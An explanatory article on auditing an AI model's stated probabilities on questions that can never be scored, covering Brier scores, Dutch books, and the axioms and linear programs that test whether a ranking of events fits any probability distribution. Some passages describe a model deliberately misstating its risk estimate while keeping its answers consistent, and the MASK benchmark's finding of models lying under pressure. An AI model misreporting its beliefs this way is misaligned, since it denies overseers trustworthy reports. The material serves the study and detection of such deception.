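# Auditing AI beliefs that cannot be scored: what the rank order of probabilities reveals

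## Why some AI beliefs cannot be scored, and what a coherence audit tests instead

A coherence audit tests the probabilities that an AI system states. The auditor asks logically related questions and checks whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the answers. The test doesn't require outcomes, so it also works on questions whose answers can never be marked right or wrong. Some versions use the numbers the system gives, while others use only their order, as in "A given B is likelier than C given D".

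Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, readily answer questions even when nobody can score the answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is a good answer. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk suspects that the 10% figure is an average of what people have written, shaped by training. The question also has no deadline,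 so it can never be resolved as "no", and if the catastrophe did happen, few people would be able to score the forecast.

A question is unscorable if nobody will observe its outcome, or if the outcome will come too late to be useful. The simplest examples are questions about the far future. The answer to a question about the year 2100 will arrive long after people have stopped using the model that made the forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that long-range questions are very important for decisions, but that checking forecasts on them against the truth is infeasible.

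Counterfactual questions cannot be scored, however long we wait. If a city vaccinated nobody, no later event will show how many people would have caught the disease had it vaccinated half the population. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim* that we cannot observe both what happened after an intervention and what would have happened without it. A conditional question, such as "If X happens, will Y follow?", can be scored like an ordinary forecast, but only if X happens. Paleka and colleagues therefore allow conditional questions to resolve as "None" when X never happens, as well as true or false when it does.

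One way around this problem is to ask about an artificial world. Lee and colleagues ran simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics up to a chosen moment, gave language models a report on each world's state, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed most of the worlds 1,000 times from that moment with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event occurs is a good estimate of its true probability. This works for rare events, conditionals and interventions too. The method can score a model's forecasting in general, but not its 10% answer about extinction, because nobody has a simulator for that.

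### Scoring a forecast when the outcome arrives

For ordinary forecasts, evaluators use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the event that then occurs into a number. The best-known rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", meaning that they announce something other than what they expect because it will earn a better mark. For a yes-or-no question, the usual modern form of the Brier score is

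(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) In his example, ten real rain forecasts averaged 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

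A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually hold. It is *strictly proper* if any other statement has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory, but for the Brier score two lines of algebra are enough. Suppose a forecaster's real probability is p and the stated one is r. The expected score is

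p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Only the term (r − p)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero only when r equals p. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from stating 70% and 0.25 from stating 90%.

Scoring a forecast requires knowing the outcome, o. A 10% answer on extinction has a Brier score of 0.01 if extinction doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and there is no way to learn which. The evaluator therefore cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one. The incentive to be honest also disappears, because it came entirely from the expected score.

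Calibration, another common standard, also depends on known outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things given a 70% chance turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, add that calibration is a weak standard even where outcomes exist. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though it would assign 60% to each of two answers that cannot both be right.

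### Events, atoms and coherence

That last defect can be detected without knowing any outcome, which makes a coherence audit possible. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed the general approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. When nobody can judge whether a model is correct, an evaluator can still look for answers that break simple logical rules. They found that the language model GPT-4 forecast sports records moving back and forth over time, which is impossible because a record changes only when someone beats it.

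To say exactly what such a check tests takes a few definitions. An *event* is anything that either happens or does not. Take two: people have a permanent settlement on the Moon by 2100, and people have landed on Mars by 2100. Together they distinguish four possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. These are the *atoms*, the finest mutually exclusive possibilities that the questions in an audit distinguish. A *probability distribution* gives each atom a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. For example:

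| | Mars landing | No Mars landing |
|---|---|---|
| Moon settlement | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No Moon settlement | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The *probability* of an event is the total weight of its atoms, so the settlement has probability 0.3 and the landing 0.5. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), if P(B) is not zero. Here the settlement given a landing has probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the settlement given no landing has probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

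A set of answers is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution could have produced all of them. Paleka and colleagues give a simple example of incoherence, in which a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election and the Republicans a 60% chance too. The possible outcomes are a Democratic win, a Republican win and a win by someone else. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so the first two cannot both be 60%.

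The traditional way to show what is wrong with such numbers is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that makes that person lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning, and so pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win and another 60 cents for the matching Republican ticket. The tickets cost $1.20 together and pay back at most $1. A smaller inconsistency also guarantees a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation pays $1.02 for a pair of bets certain to return $1. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using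 this theorem to evaluate AI systems, because one can check for a Dutch book without knowing which events occur. The size of the guaranteed gain to the other side of the bets then serves as a measure of incoherence.

Language models mostly do not bet, but there is also an argument for coherence based on accuracy. *Are language models rational?* (2024) cites a result by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower Brier score whatever happens. In the election case, giving each party 60% produces a total Brier score of 0.52 if either party wins and 0.72 if neither does. Giving each party 50% produces a total of 0.50 in every case. An auditor can therefore say that the model could have done better before the election takes place, or even if it never does. The 50% forecasts are guaranteed to score better than the 60% ones, but they may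 still be poor.

### Why an auditor might prefer ranks to numbers

A *numerical check* uses the stated figures, for instance by testing whether P(A) and P(not A) add up to one. An *ordinal check* uses only which probability is larger. The auditor can read the order off a model's numbers or ask the model which of two things is likelier. Either way, the order can be incoherent. If a model ranks "a Moon settlement and a Mars landing" above "a Mars landing", no probability distribution fits, because the landing happens whenever both happen. It is also incoherent for a model to rate the settlement likelier if there is a landing, and likelier if there isn't, than it does with no condition given. The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it cannot be lower than both.

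Ranks are useful mainly because they do not depend on how a system uses the numerical scale. A model might have coherent probabilities internally but output the square of each. If its internal probabilities for a landing and no landing are 50% each, it will output 25% for both and fail a numerical check that the two sum to 100%. Its rankings will still be correct, because squaring never changes which of two probabilities is larger.

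Something like this may happen in practice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments) and asked about each case in 16 ways, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all 16 responses. In weaker models, the responses sometimes seemed to reflect a shared hidden number, but the scale changed with the way the question was asked. Such inconsistencies were much rarer in the most capable models, whose stated probabilities measured the hidden number fairly well. This argument for ranks is therefore strongest for weaker systems. It also works only if the auditor compares answers to questions in the same format, since differences in scale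 can change the order.

In a strategy game, one of their simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the future and let models revise a forecast. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were bad at judging how far to move it, and across all cases the revised forecasts were on average no better than the originals. Judging whether a fact makes an outcome more or less likely is an ordinal judgement, and the models were much better at that than at estimating the probabilities themselves.

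Ranks are also less sensitive to noise. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model shouldn't be discarded just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Such variation is common. In Kauk's data, a little over half of the variation in single answers came from stable differences between models and settings, and the rest changed from run to run. A two-point shift alters a ranking only when another event lies within two points, so near-ties remain a problem.

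Checking only the rank order of probabilities misses some real incoherence. A model that gives 51% to both a claim and its negation ranks them equal, which is the correct ranking for the two sides of a fair coin. Giving 60% to a Democratic win and 60% to a Republican win also looks like a tie, but the auditor can detect the incoherence by comparing each party's victory with its defeat. The model ranks a Democratic win above a Democratic defeat, and a Republican win is one way for the Democrats to be defeated, so a Democratic win must rank above a Republican win. The same reasoning with the parties swapped gives the opposite order. How much an ordinal check can detect therefore depends heavily on which comparisons the auditor includes.

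### Three faults, and the question of belief

There are three different ways for a set of answers to go wrong, and a coherence audit bears on them very unequally.

The answers may be *incoherent*, in which case no probability distribution fits them and an audit with the right questions will show this. They may be *coherent but mistaken*. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%, which is absurd but coherent whatever events one asks about. Or the answers may be *distorted on purpose*, where the system has one estimate and states another. For example, a model might put some danger at 30% but say 3%. Its answers may contradict each other if it does this on one question and answers the related ones honestly, but they can be consistent if it adjusts all of them to fit a false picture.

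*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) clearly distinguishes being mistaken from being dishonest. It defines a model as inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and as lying when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending that someone accept the statement as true. The researchers pressured models to say something false about a fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally several times and took the consistent neutral answer as the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Comparing a statement with a belief does not in principle require knowing the truth, so the method might extend to unscorable questions. However, it assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, so a model that gave the same false answer in both settings without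 believing it would be judged honest but mistaken.

An auditor has only a model's answers to work with. Matta and colleagues point out that if those answers are incoherent, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or its answers misreport them, or both. As a partial remedy, they reword the questions. If the answers stay the same and still contradict each other, the fault is more likely in the beliefs than in the measurement.

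Researchers also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Kauk says that model outputs are not beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that the confidence a model reports is an unreliable indicator of its degrees of belief, if it has any. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, whose view is summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), look for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before attributing a belief, rather than relying on a single verbal report. *Are language models rational?* doubts that models with only their initial training on text are under any obligation to be coherent, but treats models further trained for truthfulness differently. Smolin and Wilder ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it does, and find that it does for the most capable models.

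A coherence audit doesn't need to settle whether a contradiction arose in the model's beliefs or in how it reported them. Someone who plans around a 60% chance for each of two claims that can't both be true has bad advice either way. The question matters more for deliberate distortion, which requires the system to have another estimate that it isn't stating. That estimate may be hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Two answers from different conversations may then conflict only because the model was playing a different role in each. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role.

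## The rules a ranking of events must obey

An auditor who has collected a model's rankings has to determine whether any probability distribution fits them. Checking the comparisons two at a time is not enough, because four or five can be inconsistent together even when every smaller group is consistent. Mathematicians took almost thirty years to find a complete test.

Bruno de Finetti, who also proved the Dutch book theorem, began the search for these rules in 1931, when he proposed a few axioms for judgements of the form "X is at least as likely as Y". According to Regoli's *Comparative Probability Orderings* (1998), he aimed to derive numerical probability from purely qualitative rules.

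### De Finetti's axioms

Suppose that exactly one of five countries, a, b, c, d and e, will be the first to land a person on Mars. That makes five atoms, and {a, c} is the event that either a or c gets there first. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as likely as Y", and X ≻ Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Ω is the event that is certain to happen, ∅ is the event that cannot happen, and X ∪ Y means "X or Y". The axioms, in the form given by Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, are these:

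| Axiom | In symbols | A ranking that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality: a certain event is likelier than an impossible one | Ω ≻ ∅ | The model answers "equally likely" to every question |
| Non-negativity: nothing is less likely than an impossible event | X ≽ ∅ | "a and b are both first" ranks above "e is first" |
| Transitivity: comparisons carry over | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a |
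| Totality: of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The model will not say how a compares with b |
| Quasi-additivity: adding the same separate possibility to both sides keeps the order | If Z overlaps neither X nor Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z | a ranks above b, but {b, c} ranks above {a, c} |

Most of the constraints on a ranking come from quasi-additivity. Together with non-negativity, it implies that an event can never rank below one of its own parts. For example, {b} ranks at least as high as the impossible event by non-negativity, and adding a to both sides gives {a, b} ≽ {a}. A ranking therefore cannot place "a Moon settlement and a Mars landing" above "a Mars landing".

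The axiom also lets an auditor remove the outcomes that two events share. It follows that X ≽ Y exactly when "not Y" ≽ "not X", so the upper half of a complete ranking is the lower half in reverse order, with each event replaced by its complement. The auditor can also add comparisons. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then adding c to both sides of a ≻ b gives {a, c} ≻ {b, c}, and adding b to both sides of c ≻ d gives {b, c} ≻ {b, d}. By transitivity, {a, c} ≻ {b, d}.

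*Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) shows that quasi-additivity and the other basic rules support the same patterns of reasoning as adding up probabilities when the events involved do not overlap, but are more limited when they do.

### A ranking that obeys every axiom and fits no distribution

De Finetti conjectured that his axioms were enough, meaning that every ranking of finitely many events that obeys them is representable (it matches the order given by some probability distribution). In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five atoms. It contains these four comparisons, each shown with what it implies about the probabilities:

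- d ≻ {a, c}, so P(d) > P(a) + P(c)
- {b, c} ≻ {a, d}, so P(b) + P(c) > P(a) + P(d)
- {a, e} ≻ {c, d}, so P(a) + P(e) > P(c) + P(d)
- {a, c, d} ≻ {b, e}, so P(a) + P(c) + P(d) > P(b) + P(e)

Add up the inequalities for d, {b, c} and {a, e}. The left sides contain each of the five atoms once, and the right sides contain a, c and d twice each. Cancelling one a, one c and one d from both sides leaves

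P(b) + P(e) > P(a) + P(c) + P(d)

which contradicts the comparison of {a, c, d} with {b, e}. No distribution can satisfy all four.

Adding just the inequalities for {b, c} and {a, e} shows why the axioms miss this. After cancelling, the sum is P(b) + P(e) > 2P(d). No event contains d twice, so no comparison between events expresses this inequality directly, and we cannot use it when applying quasi-additivity or transitivity. The axioms therefore allow either ranking of {b, e} and {a, c, d}.

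Christian and Slinko (2005), in *Answers to Two Questions of Fishburn on Subset Comparisons*, print the ranking. From the bottom, with braces left out, it runs

∅ ≺ a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ ab ≺ ac ≺ d ≺ ad ≺ bc ≺ e ≺ abc ≺ bd ≺ cd ≺ ae ≺ abd ≺ be ≺ acd ≺ …

and the rest is the mirror image. Nothing about it looks odd. It is also very close to being representable. If a, b, c, d and e have probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 sixteenths, no comparison in the ranking comes out reversed, but the four in the list above come out as exact ties (4 against 4, 5 against 5, 7 against 7 and 8 against 8). Swapping be and acd in the middle of the ranking repairs it. Probabilities in the proportions 4, 10, 11, 16 and 24 then fit every comparison.

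### Scott's cancellation axiom

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found conditions that are strong enough. The logician Dana Scott gave a simpler version in 1964, which Konek calls Isovalence and others call the finite cancellation axiom. It uses two lists of events of the same length, X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ, in which an event may appear more than once. Suppose that in every possible world the two lists contain the same number of true statements. The axiom is then:

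If Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i, then Yᵢ ≽ Xᵢ for every i.

Suppose both lists must contain the same number of true events whatever happens. Then if every X is at least as likely as its partner, no X can be strictly likelier. This is because the probabilities in a list add up to the expected number of true events in it, so both lists must have the same total.

In the Mars example, put the higher-ranked events in one list and the lower-ranked events in the other, and count the truths for each possible winner:

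| First on Mars | True among d, {b, c}, {a, e}, {a, c, d} | True among {a, c}, {a, d}, {c, d}, {b, e} |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 1 |

The ranking breaks Scott's axiom because the two lists have the same count in every row, yet each event in the first list ranks strictly above its partner in the second.

*Scott's theorem* is that a ranking of finitely many events is representable if and only if it satisfies non-triviality, non-negativity, totality and the cancellation axiom. Transitivity and quasi-additivity are not listed because they are special cases of cancellation. Transitivity follows from applying cancellation to the lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X, which contain the same events and therefore the same number of truths. Quasi-additivity follows from applying it to the lists X, Y ∪ Z and Y, X ∪ Z.

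*Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) gives a betting version, which treats X ≻ Y as willingness to accept a gamble that pays $1 if X happens and costs $1 if Y happens. A complete ranking without ties that obeys de Finetti's axioms is representable if and only if no collection of accepted gambles cancels out exactly. The four gambles in the Mars example do cancel out. Together they pay nothing whichever country wins, so someone who paid a cent for each would lose four cents.

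### Why the theorem is true

The counting argument above proves one direction. For the other, Scott's proof uses geometry to produce a distribution for any ranking that obeys the axioms. Each comparison X ≽ Y becomes a list with one number per atom, which is 1 for an atom in X only, −1 for an atom in Y only, and 0 otherwise. With the atoms in alphabetical order, d ≻ {a, c} becomes (−1, 0, −1, 1, 0). A distribution is also a list of five numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives P(X) − P(Y), which has to be at least zero for each comparison and above zero for each strict one.

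Each list of numbers is a point in five-dimensional space. Konek's presentation of the proof uses two sets of these points. A contains every sum of the ranking's comparisons, each multiplied by any non-negative number. U contains every weighted average of the strict comparisons with their signs reversed.

Suppose A and U have a point in common. Then some combination of comparisons, including at least one strict one, adds up to zero for every atom. Since the entries are whole numbers, the multipliers can be too, and a multiplier of 3 means listing a comparison three times. This gives two lists with the same number of truths in every world and a strict comparison between them, which the cancellation axiom forbids.

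So if the axiom holds, A and U do not meet. Both sets are convex (the straight line between any two points in a set stays in that set), so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface runs between them. The direction at right angles to this surface is given by one number per atom. If we multiply each coordinate of a point by the number for its atom and add the results, the total is at least zero for every point in A and below zero for every point in U, so the numbers put every comparison in the right order. None of the numbers is negative, by non-negativity, and their sum is positive, by non-triviality. Dividing each number by the sum therefore turns them into probabilities.

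### How many comparisons a contradiction can involve

The cancellation axiom covers lists of every length, so it is an infinite family of conditions. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axiom schemes can replace it without a more powerful rule of inference. For a fixed number of atoms n, however, Conder and Slinko (2004) report in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* that any contradiction can be shown with at most n + 1 different comparisons, although some may have to be repeated.

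In a complete ranking without ties, de Finetti's axioms exclude every contradiction among two or three comparisons, so any remaining contradiction involves at least four. Conder and Slinko found 270 rankings of six atoms whose smallest contradiction involves five comparisons, and they constructed a ranking of seven atoms whose smallest contradiction involves seven. An auditor who looks only for familiar patterns, such as cycles of three, will therefore miss some incoherent rankings.

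### Rankings with gaps

Scott's theorem assumes totality, which few audits will satisfy. Five atoms give 32 events and 496 pairs, so the auditor will probably ask about only some of the pairs. The system may also decline to answer. Konek gives the example of having no opinion on whether copper is more likely to cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to cost over £3. He notes an argument that this is the right response to thin evidence. Leaving a pair unranked for this reason violates totality but does not make the ranking inconsistent.

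Gaps in a ranking can also cause harmless violations of quasi-additivity. In another of Konek's examples, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors. A contestant thinks door a is likelier than b, and b likelier than c, but has no further opinions. Quasi-additivity requires the contestant to think the car is likelier to be behind a or c than behind b or c ({a, c} ≻ {b, c}), a comparison the contestant has never considered. The contestant's opinions still fit probabilities of 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c.

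An auditor therefore needs to know whether at least one distribution agrees with every comparison the system has made, strict and non-strict. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives an exact condition for this, answering a question Konek had left open. Suppose we select comparisons from the list, with repeats allowed and at least one of them strict. If there is no possible world in which more of the higher-ranked events than the lower-ranked ones are true, counting repeats, then the list is incoherent. If no selection has this property, some distribution fits. Mierzewski notes that a similar condition can be extracted from the 1959 paper, and Regoli's survey contains an equivalent one in terms of bets.

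A system might also have *imprecise* probabilities, represented by a set of distributions rather than one, and rank X at or above Y only if every distribution in the set makes X at least as probable as Y. Such a system always passes, because an average of its distributions fits all its comparisons. Konek describes a stricter standard, under which the system must also accept every comparison that its other comparisons imply. An auditor applying that standard would be faulting the system for missing comparisons, and would need to ask about them first.

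If an audit doesn't penalize unanswered comparisons, a system can avoid contradictions by answering few of them. Finding no contradictions is much stronger evidence of consistency after 200 answered comparisons than after ten, so the auditor should report both the number of questions and the number of refusals.

### The test as a linear program

Nobody has to search through lists of events by hand. The auditor can look for the distribution directly with a *linear program*, which maximises a quantity subject to inequalities that contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. The unknowns here are one probability per atom and a margin t:

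- maximise t
- subject to P(X) − P(Y) ≥ t for every strict comparison X ≻ Y
- and P(X) − P(Y) ≥ 0 for every comparison X ≽ Y
- with all atom probabilities at least zero and adding up to one

If the largest possible margin t is above zero, the list is coherent and the solution is a distribution that fits it. The margin is needed because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities directly. Ibeling and colleagues use the same technique in a proof, and Conder and Slinko used linear programming to sort thousands of rankings into representable and non-representable. A tie between X and Y becomes the equation P(X) = P(Y). If the tie may be due to rounding, as when a model gives 10% to many events, it is safer to leave that equation out.

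In the Mars example, the best margin without the comparison of {a, c, d} and {b, e} is 0.2, with probabilities of 0.4 for b, 0.2 for d and 0.4 for e. Including that comparison reduces the best margin to zero, and the set of sixteenths given earlier is one of the solutions.

For a list that contains only strict comparisons, the margin also measures how incoherent the list is. If the margin is zero, some distribution reverses none of the comparisons, but every such distribution turns at least one of them into a tie. If the margin is negative, every distribution reverses at least one. Suppose one of three candidates must win an election and a model ranks each candidate's victory above that candidate's defeat. The best margin is −1/3. An opponent who spreads $1 of stakes evenly over the three corresponding gambles wins 33 cents whoever is elected, so this is a Dutch book made from rankings alone.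 Slinko notes that a complete ranking without ties that obeys de Finetti's axioms can lead to such a sure loss only if there are at least six atoms.

When the test fails, the auditor also gets an explanation. A theorem proved by Theodore Motzkin in 1951 guarantees that if no distribution fits, there are whole-number multipliers for the comparisons that make them cancel, and standard software can compute them along with the solution. Comparisons with a multiplier of zero play no part in the contradiction. What remains in the Mars example is a list that anyone can check:

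- d is likelier to be first than a or c.
- b or c is likelier than a or d.
- a or e is likelier than c or d.
- a, c or d is likelier than b or e.

At least one of these has to go. The list cannot show which one, but it does show which questions to ask again.

The auditor can use the same method to choose new questions. To find out whether a coherent set of answers implies X ≻ Y, the auditor adds the opposite comparison, Y ≽ X, and runs the program again. If the best margin is no longer above zero, no distribution fits the longer list, so the original answers imply X ≻ Y. Regoli gives an equivalent condition. For example, if the system answers d ≻ {a, c}, {b, c} ≻ {a, d} and {a, e} ≻ {c, d}, adding {a, c, d} ≽ {b, e} brings the best margin down to zero. The three answers therefore imply {b, e} ≻ {a, c, d}. This is a good pair to ask about next, because a system that reasons about each question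 separately may well get it wrong.

The first practical difficulty is size. If k yes-or-no claims are logically independent, they create 2ᵏ atoms, which is 1,024 for ten claims and about a million for twenty. Ibeling and colleagues recall that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be true. They also recall that if a solution exists, there is one with no more positive-probability atoms than there are inequalities. A few dozen comparisons therefore never require a complicated distribution, although a suitable one may be hard to find.

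A more serious difficulty is that the auditor and the system must use the same atoms. The contradiction in the Mars example depends on exactly one country being first. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a joint mission by b and e, with 0.1 for a, 0.1 for c, 0.3 for d, and 0.1 for nobody ever going. Then all four comparisons are correct. For example, "b or c" has probability 0.5 against 0.4 for "a or d", and "a, c or d" has 0.5 against 0.4 for "b or e". The audit would report these coherent beliefs as incoherent. To prevent this, the questions have to state that joint missions do not count and that somebody does land.

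### How hard the test is to pass by luck

With three atoms, there are six events to rank, leaving out ∅ and Ω, and 720 ways to rank them without ties. Only 12 of these rankings are representable. Suppose the atoms are labelled so that a ≺ b ≺ c. Quasi-additivity then determines every comparison except the one between c and {a, b}. If the probabilities of a, b and c are in the ratio 1:2:4, c ranks higher, and if they are in the ratio 2:3:4, {a, b} does. Each of the six ways to label the atoms therefore gives two rankings, for a total of 12. Christian and Slinko show these rankings on a triangle in which each point is a distribution over three atoms. The lines on which two events are equally likely divide the triangle into 12 regions, one for each ranking.

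With four atoms there are 14 events and about 87 billion possible rankings, of which 336 are representable, so a random ranking would pass about four times in a billion. With five atoms, the chance is about 2 in 10²⁸.

The table counts only rankings without ties, and rankings that differ only in how the atoms are labelled count as one. The numbers of representable rankings come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, which also gives 214,580,603 for seven atoms.

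| Atoms | Events to rank | Rankings that obey de Finetti's axioms | Representable rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 30 | 546 | 516 |
| 6 | 62 | 169,444 | 124,187 |

An auditor needs only de Finetti's axioms to check a complete ranking with up to four atoms. The figure of 546 for five atoms comes from Conder and Slinko's computer enumeration, which corrected the 561 that Peter Fishburn had reported in 1996. Of these 546 rankings, 30 are not representable, or about 5%. With six atoms the share rises to 27%. An auditor has little reason to stop at de Finetti's axioms in any case, since the linear program tests every condition at once.

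Doing better than random answers shows little, though, because even a poor model will usually rank "a or b" above "a". With three atoms, 48 rankings place every event above its own parts, and 12 of these are representable. A system that knew only this rule and otherwise guessed would therefore pass a three-atom audit a quarter of the time. With four atoms there are 1,680,384 such rankings, and the same system would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. Two yes-or-no claims, such as the Moon settlement and the Mars landing, are enough to produce four atoms, so a demanding test needs few claims, although the auditor has to ask about most of the events that can be built from them.

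An audit also needs redundant questions, because it can expose a contradiction only by asking questions whose answers already follow from earlier answers. Christian and Slinko prove that fixing a representable ranking of n atoms takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and sometimes that number is enough. With three atoms, a ≺ b and {a, b} ≺ c determine all the rest. A system that answered only those two questions could never contradict itself, because every possible pair of answers fits some probability distribution.

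## The rules a ranking of conditional probabilities must obey

An audit needs questions whose answers constrain one another, and conditional questions provide many. For example, if a model estimates the probability of a Moon settlement both if people land on Mars and if they don't, its overall probability for the settlement must lie between those two estimates to be consistent with them.

A *conditional comparison* involves four events. The notation A | B ≽ C | D means that A given B is at least as likely as C given D, and A | B ≻ C | D means that this holds but the reverse does not. A complete ranking of conditional comparisons is representable if there is a probability distribution for which P(A | B) ≥ P(C | D) exactly when A | B ≽ C | D. An ordinary comparison of A with C is the special case in which B and D are both certain. Statisticians make conditional comparisons when they ask whether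 one hypothesis makes the data more likely than another does. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, argue that two standard principles about evidence still apply to experimenters who can justify only such comparisons, not numerical probabilities.

Conditions greatly increase the number of possible questions. Without them, the Moon settlement and the Mars landing give 14 events to rank, which form 91 pairs to compare. If any possible event can serve as a condition, there are 50 conditional events whose probability is not automatically zero or one, and they form 1,225 pairs. An auditor will see only a small part of such a ranking.

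### The search for a complete set of rules

The mathematician Bernard Koopman published axioms for conditional comparisons in 1940. Ibeling and colleagues quote his view that "more likely than" expresses "the primordial intuition of probability" and that numbers are a later construction. Duncan Luce addressed the problem in 1968 and Zoltan Domotor in 1969. In *Necessary and Sufficient Qualitative Axioms for Conditional Probability* (1982), Suppes and Zanotti count Domotor's as the only earlier attempt to find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

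Conditional probabilities are awkward to rank because "A given B" is not an event. The event "a Moon settlement" is a set of atoms, but "a Moon settlement given a Mars landing" is neither true nor false if nobody lands. So we cannot add the same event to both sides of a comparison, or count the true statements in two lists, as we can for the rankings in Scott's theorem.

Domotor got around this by turning each conditional comparison into a comparison of products. If B and D have positive probability, A | B ≽ C | D holds exactly when

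P(A and B) × P(D) ≥ P(C and D) × P(B)

We can think of each product as the probability that one event happens in one copy of the world and another event happens in a second, independent copy. Domotor's axioms include a version of Scott's cancellation axiom for these products, and also a multiplicative version, which lets us multiply several comparisons together and cancel the factors that appear on both sides.

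Every probability distribution obeys these axioms. It is less clear that every ranking that obeys them fits a distribution, because Ibeling and colleagues found a step in Domotor's proof that seems to need more justification. The geometric argument behind Scott's theorem produces a table of weights, one for each pair of atoms from the two copies of the world. Domotor needs a table in which each weight is the product of the two atoms' probabilities. For two atoms with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the products are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. The weights 1/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 5/12 put the pairs in the same order, but no pair of probabilities generates them. So finding a table that fits the ranking doesn't guarantee that a distribution fits it. Ibeling and colleagues proved that the axioms for products are sufficient when there are only two atoms, and in 2023 they left the general case open. An auditor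 can therefore conclude that no distribution fits a ranking that violates Domotor's axioms, but can't necessarily conclude that one fits a ranking that obeys them.

Suppes and Zanotti ranked sums of events as well as single events. For example, if five copies of "A given B" rank equal to two certain events, then P(A | B) must be 2/5. They proved that a ranking of conditional events fits a conditional probability if and only if it can be extended to a ranking of all such sums that obeys their six axioms. This settles the theoretical question in a sense, but the condition involves infinitely many comparisons that nobody has made, so it gives an auditor with thirty answers no direct way to test them.

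### Testing an arbitrary list of answers

In the 1990s, Giulianella Coletti, Angelo Gilio and Romano Scozzafava developed a theory that covers any finite list of conditional events, which is what an auditor faces. The auditor can ask about A given B without asking about B alone or about A and B together.

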